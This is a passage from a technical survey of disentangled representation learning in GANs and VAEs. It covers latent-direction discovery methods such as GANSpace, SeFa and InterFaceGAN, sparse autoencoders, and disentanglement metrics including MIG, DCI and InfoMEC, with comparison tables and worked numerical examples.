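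The same idea gives a score that requires neither labels nor an encoder. Zhu and colleagues generate 10,000 pairs of images and train a new network on a small share of them (1%, or 100 pairs, for dSprites and Shapes3D) to predict which latent changed, given the difference between the images. The score is the network's accuracy on the remaining pairs. Complicated remixings should lower the score because their effects are hard to learn from so few examples. Diagonal movement is less likely to lower it, since it is as regular as horizontal movement.

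In their 2021 paper, Zhu and colleagues therefore add assumptions about what people find interpretable. One module restricts each latent's effect to a limited area of the image, and a new loss encourages each latent to make a visually simple change. The area restriction could separate wall colour from floor colour, because a latent that mixes the two has to alter both areas, but it could not separate an object's horizontal position from its vertical position, since both affect the same area.

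### Limiting the information as well

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IB-GAN*, work that dates back to 2018, argue that InfoGAN lacks the pressure towards compression that a β-VAE has. They drop the separate noise input and use $z$ for the whole code. A small encoder turns $z$ into a noisy intermediate vector $r$ with distribution $e(r\mid z)$, and the generator draws the image from $r$ alone. All information about $z$ must pass through $r$ to reach the image, so

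$$I(z;x)\le I(z;r)\le\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(r\mid z)\,\|\,m(r))\big],$$

where $m(r)$ is a standard normal distribution. Training adds the lower bound from InfoGAN as a reward and this upper bound, multiplied by β, as a penalty:

$$\min_{G,q,e}\max_D\;V(D,G)-\mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid x)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(r\mid z)\,\|\,m(r))\big].$$

At $\beta=0$ the objective reduces to InfoGAN's, while a very large $\beta$ removes all information about $z$ from the images. On dSprites, disentanglement was best for $\beta$ between about 0.07 and 0.21. With $\beta=0.212$, the coordinates of $r$ began to carry information at different times during training, much as Burgess and colleagues had found for the $\beta$-VAE.

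The encoder's separate noise level for each coordinate better explains the disentanglement, since it can favour particular axes, as in a β-VAE. Jeon and colleagues attribute the disentanglement partly to the independent coordinates of $m(r)$, but a standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation, so it favours no particular axes. They do not report an experiment with correlated noise, which could test the noise explanation.

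### InfoGAN or a VAE?

Early comparisons favoured VAEs. Kim and Mnih found that every InfoGAN they trained on MNIST eventually failed, with the discriminator classifying all images as real. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure. They switched to InfoWGAN-GP, which uses the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images and penalises steep gradients in the discriminator. The change made training stable but did not prevent information from leaking into the noise.

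On dSprites, InfoWGAN-GP had four continuous codes and one three-way code for shape. The experiments covered many values of λ, the learning rate and the number of noise variables. Even the best run learned only scale as a separate factor, and it encoded position in the code meant for shape. Some traversals contained blank images. Neither five continuous codes nor a larger network improved the scores.

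Lin and colleagues later showed that much of this gap came from training choices. Starting from Kim and Mnih's InfoGAN implementation, they limited how sharply the discriminator could respond to changes in an image and adjusted the learning rates. These changes raised the dSprites score from 0.59 to 0.82, about level with FactorVAE. The table's first column of scores comes from their paper, which takes most of the VAE results from earlier publications. The other columns come from Jeon and colleagues. The last two columns give the Fréchet Inception distance, where lower values mean better images.

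| Model | dSprites score (2019) | dSprites score (2025) | Distance on CelebA | Distance on chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | – | 0.40 | 8.4 | 27.9 |
| InfoGAN | 0.82 | 0.61 | 9.3 | 25.6 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 0.80 | 7.4 | 25.5 |
| VAE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 129.7 | 56.2 |
| β-VAE | 0.63 | 0.69 | 131.0 | 91.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.79 | 125.0 | 57.3 |
| FactorVAE | 0.83 | 0.81 | 109.7 | 44.7 |

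InfoGAN's score differs by 0.21 between the two papers and β-TCVAE's by 0.17. Both differences are larger than the gap between the best GAN and the best VAE in either column. The ranking also depends on the measure. FactorVAE beat InfoGAN-CR on two of seven measures in Lin and colleagues' dSprites experiments. *Inference-InfoGAN* (2021) reports a score 0.066 higher than InfoGAN-CR's on the measure used in the table. The GAN and VAE papers generally used the true factors to tune their models, so we can't use any of these scores to predict what a user without labels would get.

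Hsu and colleagues compared the methods more broadly, using the same generator architecture for each on Shapes3D, MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. Modularity averaged 0.50 for InfoWGAN-GP and 0.59 for the β-VAE. A linear model also recovered the factors less well from InfoWGAN-GP's codes than from the β-VAE's. Restricting each code to a short list of values raised InfoWGAN-GP's modularity to 0.63, but it raised an ordinary autoencoder's more, from 0.40 to 0.76. The restricted GAN scored lower than the restricted autoencoder on every data set except the photographs of MPI3D, where the GAN scored 0.62 and the autoencoder 0.61.

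Methods do not transfer easily between VAEs and GANs. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a total correlation penalty did not improve disentanglement in GANs, and the contrastive test did not seem to help the best VAEs.

The number of latents also matters less for a VAE, because it can make an unneeded one equal to the prior. When Kim and Mnih gave InfoGAN a third continuous code on MNIST, more information about the digit's type moved into the continuous codes. With only two categories, that information also spread into the noise. Lin and colleagues gave their dSprites models exactly five codes, one for each true factor, but someone with an unfamiliar data set would have to guess the number. InfoGAN handles discrete factors more easily than a standard VAE does. It draws a categorical code from a fixed distribution, so it can train with ordinary gradients, while a standard VAE needs a special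 approximation.

A VAE is the more direct choice for encoding real photographs because its encoder is trained to encode them. InfoGAN's $Q$ learns to recover codes only from generated images, although it shares layers with a discriminator that also receives real ones. $Q$ also recovers only $c$, so reconstructing a particular photograph requires finding suitable noise as well. IB-GAN first estimates $z$ from the photograph and then computes $r$ from $z$.

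GANs produce clearly better images than VAEs, especially on CelebA, where the distances for VAEs are more than ten times as large. One compromise is to learn the code with a VAE and generate the image with a GAN. *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation* (2020) takes this approach after finding that the β-VAE and FactorVAE disentangled coloured and noisy versions of dSprites better than InfoGAN. Its model, ID-GAN, feeds the code learned by a β-VAE to a GAN generator. The resulting images have accurate shapes and background patterns that the VAE's decoder misses.

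## Finding directions in a generator that is already trained

InfoGAN and its successors are trained to separate factors. Another approach takes a GAN trained only to produce convincing images and looks for useful directions in its latent space afterwards. The axes of this space usually have no clear meaning, but a user can move in any direction. For a unit vector $n$, an edit replaces $G(z)$ with $G(z+\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. For some $n$, this turns the head or changes the hair colour in most of the faces the GAN generates.

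Finding directions in a trained generator does not change its image quality. It also avoids adding a weight such as β to the training objective, which would have to be tuned without labels. It may also be the only practical option. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *GANSpace* that nearly all researchers lack the computing power to train a model like BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of many object classes.

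### StyleGAN's intermediate latent space

Samples of $z$ can't show which directions correspond to factors of variation, because a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. StyleGAN, which Tero Karras and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a second latent space that is more informative. An eight-layer mapping network turns $z$ into a vector $w=M(z)$, usually with 512 coordinates. The network that generates the image starts from a constant input and receives $w$ at every layer. Each layer converts $w$ into a style code that sets the mean and variance of that layer's features.

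Researchers call the space of these vectors $\mathcal W$. Training shapes the mapping network, so the distribution of $w$ can be wider in some directions than in others. A user can also change $w$ at only some layers. In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), Shen and Zhou found that in a model of cars, early layers mainly control rotation, middle layers mainly control shape, and late layers mainly control colour.

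### PCA on the latents

GANSpace applies PCA to this distribution:

1. Draw many random vectors $z$ and compute $w$ for each.
2. Run PCA on the resulting vectors, which gives orthogonal directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in order of variance.
3. Add a multiple of one direction to $w$ and generate the image.
4. Try the same edit on different ranges of layers, and keep the versions with a clear effect.

Härkönen and colleagues tested the directions on a StyleGAN2 model of cats. When they fixed the first eight PCA coordinates and randomised the other 504, the cats kept roughly the same pose while their appearance and the background changed. Randomising only the first eight changed the pose and kept the appearance. Eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way. In all the models they explored, only about the first 20 components produced large changes in layout and viewpoint.

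Single components separated the factors less cleanly. In a model of faces, moving along the second component turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers left mostly the rotation. The PCA step needs no labels, but a person has to choose the layers by looking at the results.

BigGAN has no $\mathcal W$ space, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on the activations of its first linear layer and use regression to find the matching direction in $z$ for each principal direction. If $x_j$ is the coordinate of sample $j$ along a principal direction and $z_j$ is the sample's latent vector, the matching direction is the vector $u$ that minimises $\sum_j\|u\,x_j-z_j\|^2$.

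### Singular vectors of the weights

Shen and Zhou's method, SeFa, needs no samples at all. The first step of a generator is usually an affine map, $y=Az+b$. Moving from $z$ to $z+\alpha n$ adds $\alpha An$ to $y$, whatever the image. SeFa therefore looks for the directions that change $y$ most:

$$\max_{\|n\|=1}\|An\|^2.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues, which are also the right singular vectors of $A$. For example, take

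$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A unit step along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes $y$ by 3, and a unit step along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes it by 1, so SeFa ranks $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ first. For StyleGAN, $A$ is a stack of the matrices that turn $w$ into style codes at the chosen layers. The computation takes less than a second.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on the latents. For BigGAN's first layer, the two methods coincide. Let $\sigma$ be a singular value of $A$, with left vector $v$ and right vector $n$. With standard normal $z$, the activations have covariance $AA^\top$, so PCA finds $v$, and a sample's coordinate along it is $x=v^\top Az=\sigma\,n^\top z$. Regressing $z$ on $x$ gives $u=n/\sigma$, which is SeFa's direction apart from its length. (This assumes that SeFa analyses only this layer and does not first normalise $A$,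 as implementations usually do.)

In $\mathcal W$, PCA and SeFa can disagree, and both depend on the scale of each coordinate, which the images do not determine. Suppose the first coordinate of $w$ has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. A second generator could halve the first coordinate and double every weight that multiplies it. It would produce the same image from every $z$, but both variances would now be 1, so PCA would no longer single out any direction in that plane. The doubled weights would also change the directions SeFa finds. The impossibility theorem still applies, so if the directions found by these methods follow true factors, that must be due to the architecture and the scales that training happens to produce.

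Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions for three groups of layers in five StyleGAN models. In the first layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 directions had an obvious or meaningful effect, depending on the model. In the last layers, nearly all the directions had such an effect in the cat and church models, but far fewer did in the street scene model.

### Directions that a network can tell apart

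Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, search for directions with distinguishable effects. They keep the generator fixed and train a matrix $A$, whose $K$ columns $a_k$ are the candidate directions, together with a second network, the reconstructor. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a latent $z$, a direction number $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
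2. Generate the images $G(z)$ and $G(z+\varepsilon a_k)$.
3. Let the reconstructor predict $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from the two images.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the loss $L_{\text{class}}(k,\hat k)+0.25\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|$.

The columns of $A$ must have length 1. Without this limit, training made them very long, because a huge shift turns every image into nearly the same picture, which is easy to recognise. Predicting the step size also discourages directions that have this effect.

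This recognition test is open to the same objection as the similar one InfoGAN uses to train its generator, because a good reconstructor can tell two mixed directions apart as easily as two clean ones. Voynov and Babenko therefore also asked eleven people with a background in machine learning whether each direction consistently changed a single, easily understood factor. The last three columns show the share of positive answers.

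| Generator | Recognition accuracy, random directions | Latent axes | Learned directions | Judged interpretable, random directions | Latent axes | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

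The method clearly helped on digits and anime faces, but it was barely better than random directions on celebrity faces and the original axes on BigGAN. Recognition accuracy is also a poor measure of whether people can interpret a direction. On anime faces, the reconstructor correctly identified random directions 85% of the time, but people found none of them interpretable.

Still, Voynov and Babenko's search found edits that nobody had thought to look for. One direction in BigGAN whitens the background and leaves the main object in place. They used it to make training data for a network that separates objects from backgrounds in real photographs, and the results were competitive with those of other methods that use the same amount of supervision.

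DisCo, from Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, replaces the classifier with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for matching examples and different outputs for others. An encoder $E$ turns the effect of an edit into a vector,

$$v=\big|E(G(z+\varepsilon a_k))-E(G(z))\big|,$$

scaled to length 1. Training pulls these vectors together when they come from the same direction and pushes them apart otherwise. Two candidate directions may have the same effect, however, so DisCo treats very similar vectors from different directions as matches. A further loss encourages each edit to change only one coordinate of the encoder's output.

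This last term matters a lot. On Shapes3D, the mutual information gap (MIG) was 0.13 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.30 with the one-coordinate loss added and 0.55 with both additions. The choice of latent space mattered about as much, since the same method scored 0.24 when it searched StyleGAN2's original space $z$ instead of $\mathcal W$.

### Directions from attribute labels

Users who know which attribute they want to change can use labels to find its direction. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) first train a network on labelled CelebA photographs to predict smile, age, gender, glasses and pose. They then generate 500,000 faces, score them with the network, and fit a flat boundary in latent space between faces with and without an attribute such as glasses. The unit vector $n$ perpendicular to the boundary is the direction for that attribute.

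The method assumes that an attribute's score grows linearly with the distance from its boundary, $s=\lambda\,n^\top z$. For standard normal $z$, the correlation between two scores is then $n_1^\top n_2$, so two attributes are uncorrelated only if their directions are orthogonal. When they are not, subtracting a projection gives a direction that changes the first attribute without affecting the second:

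$$n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2.$$

If the direction for age is $n_1=(0.8,0.6)$ and the direction for glasses is $n_2=(1,0)$, their correlation is 0.8. The projected direction is $(0,0.6)$, or $(0,1)$ after rescaling to length 1. A unit step along it does not change the glasses score, but it raises the age score only 0.6 times as much as a unit step along $n_1$. When attributes are strongly correlated, the user therefore needs larger steps for the same change, and these may take the latent vector into regions that were rarely sampled during training.

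Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on a GAN of celebrity faces, measuring how much each edit changed an attribute predictor's scores. The pose score changed by 0.51 with SeFa and 0.53 with InterFaceGAN, and the gender score by 0.55 and 0.59. SeFa found no direction for glasses, because they change too little of the image to rank high. The closest match was its gender direction, which raised the glasses score by 0.09. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction raised that score by 0.24, but it also raised the "male" score by 0.37. Using labels thus makes it possible to find attributes that are missed when directions are ranked by variance, but isolating those attributes still requires the projection step.

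### Penalties that make a generator easier to read

If retraining is possible, a penalty on the generator's derivatives can make its latent space easier to interpret without adding an encoder. *The Hessian Penalty* (2020) pushes the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2G/\partial z_i\partial z_j$ towards zero for all $i\ne j$. When they are zero, the effect of changing one latent doesn't depend on the others. The method estimates these derivatives from small steps in latent space. It tends to switch off some latents, which is useful if there are more latents than factors.

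*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) penalises inner products between the columns of the Jacobian, so that different latents change the output in orthogonal directions. It applies the penalty at several layers of the generator. Earlier work on decoders uses the same orthogonality condition to identify factors from single images.

The two penalties can favour different axes. For a linear generator, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian penalty is zero for any rotation of the latents. The Jacobian penalty depends on the rotation if the Jacobian's columns have different lengths. For example, if the columns are orthogonal with lengths 2 and 1, rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees gives columns with an inner product of size 1.5.

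Suppose a generator draws a white bar of fixed height, with slightly blurred ends, that moves sideways and stretches. The user may want one latent for the bar's centre and another for its length. The Hessian penalty is lower for a code with one latent for each end, because the mixed derivatives are then zero, whereas centre and length each move both ends and make the mixed derivatives nonzero. The Jacobian's columns are orthogonal for either code, so a penalty on their orthogonality doesn't distinguish the two. Both penalties rest on assumptions about how factors affect pixels, and they can miss the factors a person would name.

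### Representations from GANs compared with VAEs

Directions alone provide edits but no code for a given photograph. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, closed this gap so that they could compare the directions with VAEs on standard scores. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary StyleGAN2 on the data set.
2. Find ten orthogonal directions in $\mathcal W$ and make them the columns of a matrix $N$.
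3. Generate 500,000 images and train an encoder to predict the ten coordinates $wN$ from each one.

The encoder then works on real images too. Besides the methods described above, the researchers tested their own method, DeepSpectral. It extends SeFa to deeper layers by taking singular vectors of the Jacobian at one fixed point. They trained eight GANs on each of Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D, changing only the random seed, and ran every method five times on each GAN. For the VAEs, they used the results of Locatello and colleagues, most of which they had to estimate from published plots.

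Khrulkov and colleagues found that the direction methods' scores were competitive with those of VAEs and usually varied less between runs. On Cars3D, GANSpace had a higher average MIG than any VAE in the comparison. Ren and colleagues later made a fairer comparison by rerunning the direction methods alongside VAEs that they trained themselves. In the table of average MIG scores, the first number in each cell comes from Khrulkov and colleagues and the second from Ren and colleagues.

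| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| SeFa | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| DisCo | – / 0.18 | – / 0.51 | – / 0.22 |
| FactorVAE | – / 0.14 | – / 0.43 | – / 0.10 |
| β-TCVAE | – / 0.08 | – / 0.41 | – / 0.11 |
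| InfoGAN-CR | – / 0.01 | – / 0.30 | – / 0.16 |

In the second set of results, both VAEs beat the four older direction methods on Shapes3D, while SeFa and GANSpace beat both VAEs on MPI3D. DisCo was the only direction method that did well on all three data sets. It had the highest MIG on each, but SeFa beat it on MPI3D on another disentanglement score, 0.32 to 0.29.

On Isaac3D, Khrulkov and colleagues compared SeFa's directions with InfoStyleGAN, a StyleGAN trained with an objective like InfoGAN's. SeFa scored 0.45, a small InfoStyleGAN 0.40 and a large one 0.33. But they trained only one GAN on this data set, so the result might not hold for another seed. They also fed the encoders' codes to a network that solves visual puzzles made from Shapes3D. With SeFa's directions, accuracy was mostly above 95%, in the same range as with VAEs.

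The scores are surprisingly good for generators that were never trained to separate factors, and Khrulkov and colleagues say that the existence of such clean directions still needs a theoretical explanation. They could not get convincing results from their own implementation of the Hessian penalty. Since the encoder learns only from generated images, the method needs a GAN that reproduces the data well. Results were slightly worse with ProGAN, an older model whose images are less realistic.

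Searching for directions can also change how well an autoencoder appears to separate factors. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) examines models that push the aggregated posterior towards a standard normal distribution but have no noise in the encoder, and so lack the diagonal posterior that helps align a VAE's axes. To find the direction for a factor, Saha and colleagues fixed its value, let the others vary, and took the direction in which the codes varied least. On Shapes3D, one such model, AVAE, had a MIG of 0.08 along its original axes and 0.67 along the new ones, while the score for β-TCVAE rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. AVAE had separated the factors well, but along rotated axes. Finding those axes required the true factor values, so the method cannot disentangle unlabelled data.

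### Edits that change other attributes

Latent directions reflect the correlations in a GAN's training images. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also moved it onto an open road, which may be because advertisers photograph sports cars that way. Turning a dog's head often also opened its mouth.

*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) measured such side effects on StyleGAN2 faces. It moved 1,000 latent vectors along each direction in small steps, recorded how strongly seven attributes correlated with the step number, and scaled the correlations to add up to 1. For the direction labelled "smile" in GANSpace, age accounted for 0.53 of the total and smiling for only 0.005. SeFa's age direction correlated more with gender (0.48) than with age (0.25). These shares reflect how consistently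 an attribute changes, not how much, and they depend on the classifiers that measure the attributes.

Vali and Bäckström's method fits a chain of straight segments through the latent distribution and uses the segments as directions, which need not be orthogonal. Twenty people ranked its edits clearly ahead of those from GANSpace, SeFa and another method for five of seven attributes. But its smile direction had a correlation of 0.31 with gender, compared with 0.40 with smiling, so the two attributes were still entangled without the orthogonality constraint.

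The effect of a direction also depends on the starting point. A small step along $n$ changes the image by $J(z)\,n$, and the Jacobian $J$ varies across the latent space. Härkönen and colleagues' edit for wrinkles aged adults but had almost no effect on children, and their make-up edit barely changed male faces. The training data probably contained few children with wrinkles or men with make-up. Large steps can also make the face look like a different person. Vali and Bäckström used a face recognition network to score how closely edited faces resembled the original person. For GANSpace's gender edit, the score fell from 0.85 for the smallest steps to 0.08 for the largest.

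One remedy is to let the direction vary with $z$. In 2018, Aditya Ramesh and colleagues proposed following a singular vector of the Jacobian and recomputing it at every step, which traces a curve. According to Voynov and Babenko, this takes a lot of computation, and the curves often mix changes of lighting with changes of shape. When Ren and colleagues replaced DisCo's fixed directions with a nonlinear network, the MIG on Shapes3D fell from 0.55 to 0.34. They suggest that such a flexible search needs more assumptions or supervision.

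### Who decides what a direction means?

In most papers on the subject, the authors name the directions themselves. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, used descriptions from crowdworkers instead. They chose directions that change the features of one BigGAN layer as little as possible, so that each edit preserves much of the scene. Workers saw a scene before and after an edit and described the main changes in their own words.

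The 5,120 descriptions of cottages, kitchens, lakes and markets contained 2,800 distinct concepts. Only 1,372 concepts occurred more than once, and 122 appeared for all four kinds of scene. People described one direction with the words "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold", so they evidently did not see a single factor in it.

In a separate test, ten people described each of 600 directions from every method. Descriptions of the layer-based directions scored 0.393 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.375 for random directions and 0.343 for GANSpace's. GANSpace picks directions that explain much of the variance in a network's features, but people agreed no more on what these directions did than on what random ones did, at least in this model.

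Schwettmann and colleagues then used regression on the descriptions to find a direction for each word. They assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since red hair and red brick are different colours. The result also depends on which changes viewers mention, so a direction gets no word if nobody comments on what it alters.

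### Sparse autoencoders in encoders and language models

Researchers also look for directions in the activations of pretrained image encoders and language models. PCA can find at most as many directions as the activation vector $h$ has coordinates, but a language model may represent far more concepts than that. A sparse autoencoder learns a longer list of directions and uses only a few of them for any one input:

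$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_df+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, usually of length 1, and the last term pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. This method fixes the axes by assuming that each feature is rarely active, rather than that a few factors are independent.

Suppose one concept moves the activations to $(1,0)$. If a learned direction points that way, the sum of $f$ is 1. If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, representing the same point takes 0.71 of each, and the sum rises to 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the original axes. But if two concepts always occur together, the activations are at $(1,1)$. The sum is then 2 with separate directions and 1.41 with a single diagonal direction, so minimizing the penalty merges the concepts. Sparsity is also a better fit for words and objects that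 are absent from most inputs than for factors such as position and size, which have a value in every dSprites image.

These preferences have not made the learned features reproducible. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Such features lack statistical identifiability, in the terms Nelson and colleagues introduced in 2026, so a single run can't give a complete list of the concepts the model uses. Features that recur could still be wrong, and checking them requires known factors, which we don't have for language models.

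## Measuring disentanglement when the factors are known

The standard test sets record the factor values behind every image, so researchers can compare them directly with a model's latents. They still have to decide what counts as success. A code might encode position and size in separate latents but spread position over three of them, or give each factor a latent too noisy to recover the factor's value from. Such a code can score well on one metric and poorly on another because the metrics measure different properties.

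### Three properties

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three properties of a code. It is modular if each latent carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies only one or a few latents, and explicit if a simple model, such as a linear one, can recover the factor values. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently arrived at the same properties and called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

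A code can have some of these properties without the others. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent factors that each take the values 0 to 3 equally often.

| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit to a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(A,\;B)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $(A,\;A,\;B)$ | yes | no | yes |
| $(A+B,\;A-B)$ | no | no | yes |
| $(4A+B,\;\text{noise})$ | no | yes | no |

Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should not be part of the definition. For example, two latents with the sine and cosine of an angle represent it better than one latent can. In their review of the scores, *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues also consider modularity more important than compactness in practice, because factors such as lighting take several numbers to describe. Compactness still matters to someone who wants one slider per factor. If a code represents every factor and has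 exactly as many latents as factors, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

If two images show shapes of the same size, a latent for size should hardly differ between them. The BetaVAE score, from Higgins and colleagues, uses this idea:

1. Choose one of the $K$ factors at random.
2. Draw $L$ pairs of images. The two images in each pair share the value of that factor, and all other factors are random.
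3. Encode the images and average the absolute differences between their posterior means, $\bar d=\frac1L\sum_l|\mu(x_l)-\mu(x'_l)|$.
4. Repeat this many times, and train a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from $\bar d$.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives $1/K$.

Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on dSprites, in a test that left out shape, even though it did not encode rotation. The model used three latents, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. When the pairs share one of these factors, the difference in the matching latent is zero. When they share rotation, none of the three differences is zero, and the classifier can learn to recognise that pattern too.

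Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, removes the trained classifier:

1. Discard latents whose posterior equals the prior, and compute each remaining latent's standard deviation $s_j$ over the data.
2. Fix one factor $k$ at a random value, and encode $L$ images that share it.
3. Find the latent $j$ with the smallest variance after dividing by $s_j^2$, and add one vote to $V_{jk}$.
4. After many votes, assign each latent to the factor for which it has the most votes.

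The score is the share of votes that agree with this assignment:

$$\frac{\sum_j\max_k V_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}V_{jk}}.$$

Kim and Mnih used 800 votes, each based on 100 images. The model that ignores rotation has only three latents to assign to four factors, so it can score no more than about 75%, which is still high for a code with no information about one factor.

### Scores based on mutual information

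The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_k\frac{I(z_{(1)};s_k)-I(z_{(2)};s_k)}{H(s_k)}.$$

Here $s_k$ is a factor, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the latents with the most and second-most information about it. The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer instead starts from each latent. If $k^*$ is the factor about which latent $j$ carries the most information, the latent's score is

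$$1-\frac{\sum_{k\ne k^*}I(z_j;s_k)^2}{(K-1)\,I(z_j;s_{k^*})^2},$$

and the code's score is the average over latents. A separate explicitness score measures how well logistic regression can pick out each factor value from the whole code.

Suppose there are two factors with an entropy of 2 bits each, and three latents with the following mutual information in bits:

| | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
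| Latent 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Latent 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The gap is $(1.6-0.2)/2=0.7$ for factor A and $(1.0-0.8)/2=0.1$ for factor B, so MIG is 0.4. The modularity scores of the latents are $1-0.1^2/1.6^2\approx0.996$, $1-0.2^2/1.0^2=0.96$ and 1, which average about 0.99. The results differ so much because MIG penalises the split of factor B between latents 2 and 3, while modularity does not, since neither latent carries much information about factor A.

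Squaring makes the modularity score lenient. Latent 2 has a fifth as much information about A as about B but loses only 0.04. The score also depends only on ratios, so a latent with 0.01 bits about B and none about A would get a perfect 1. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) calls the formula ad hoc and notes that it is undefined when there is only one factor.

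MIG has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalise a latent for encoding several factors. In the code $(4A+B,\text{noise})$, the first latent determines both factors and the second determines neither, so MIG is 1 even though the first latent's modularity score is 0. Carbonneau and colleagues describe two variants that address this. MIG-sup computes a gap for each latent instead of each factor, and JEMMIG penalises a factor's most informative latent for carrying other information.

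### Scores based on prediction

Eastwood and Williams's DCI framework trains a model to predict each factor from all $d$ latents, and extracts from it a non-negative importance $R_{jk}$ of latent $j$ for factor $k$. With $P_{jk}=R_{jk}/\sum_{k'}R_{jk'}$ and $Q_{jk}=R_{jk}/\sum_{j'}R_{j'k}$, the disentanglement of a latent and the completeness of a factor are

$$D_j=1+\sum_kP_{jk}\log_KP_{jk},\qquad C_k=1+\sum_jQ_{jk}\log_dQ_{jk}.$$

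$D_j$ is 1 when a latent matters for only one factor, and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement score weights each latent by its share of the total importance, so nearly inactive latents contribute little. Completeness is an unweighted average over factors. Informativeness comes from the prediction error. For factors scaled to between 0 and 1, Carbonneau and colleagues compute it as $1-6\,\mathrm{MSE}$, because two independent uniform variables have a mean squared difference of 1/6.

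SAP, from Kumar and colleagues, predicts each factor from one latent at a time. If $S_{jk}$ is the accuracy for latent $j$ and factor $k$, and $S_{(1)k}$ and $S_{(2)k}$ are the two highest values for that factor, then

$$\mathrm{SAP}=\frac1K\sum_k\big(S_{(1)k}-S_{(2)k}\big).$$

For a continuous factor, $S_{jk}$ is the share of variance that a linear regression explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a decision tree.

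### InfoMEC

Hsu and colleagues returned to mutual information in 2023 with InfoMEC, which has separate scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. With $N_{jk}=I(z_j;s_k)/H(s_k)$, the modularity and compactness scores are

$$\mathrm{InfoM}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j\frac{\max_kN_{jk}}{\sum_kN_{jk}}-\frac1K}{1-\frac1K},\qquad
\mathrm{InfoC}=\frac{\frac1K\sum_k\frac{\max_jN_{jk}}{\sum_jN_{jk}}-\frac1d}{1-\frac1d}.$$

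Here $d$ is the number of active latents. Hsu and colleagues prefer these ratios to a gap because a gap depends only on the two highest values. InfoE measures how simply the latents encode each factor.

The three-latent example shows how much the choice of formula matters. For the DCI row, the mutual information serves as the importance $R_{jk}$.

| Formulas | Modularity | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
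| Modularity score and MIG | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| DCI | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| InfoMEC | 0.85 | 0.56 |

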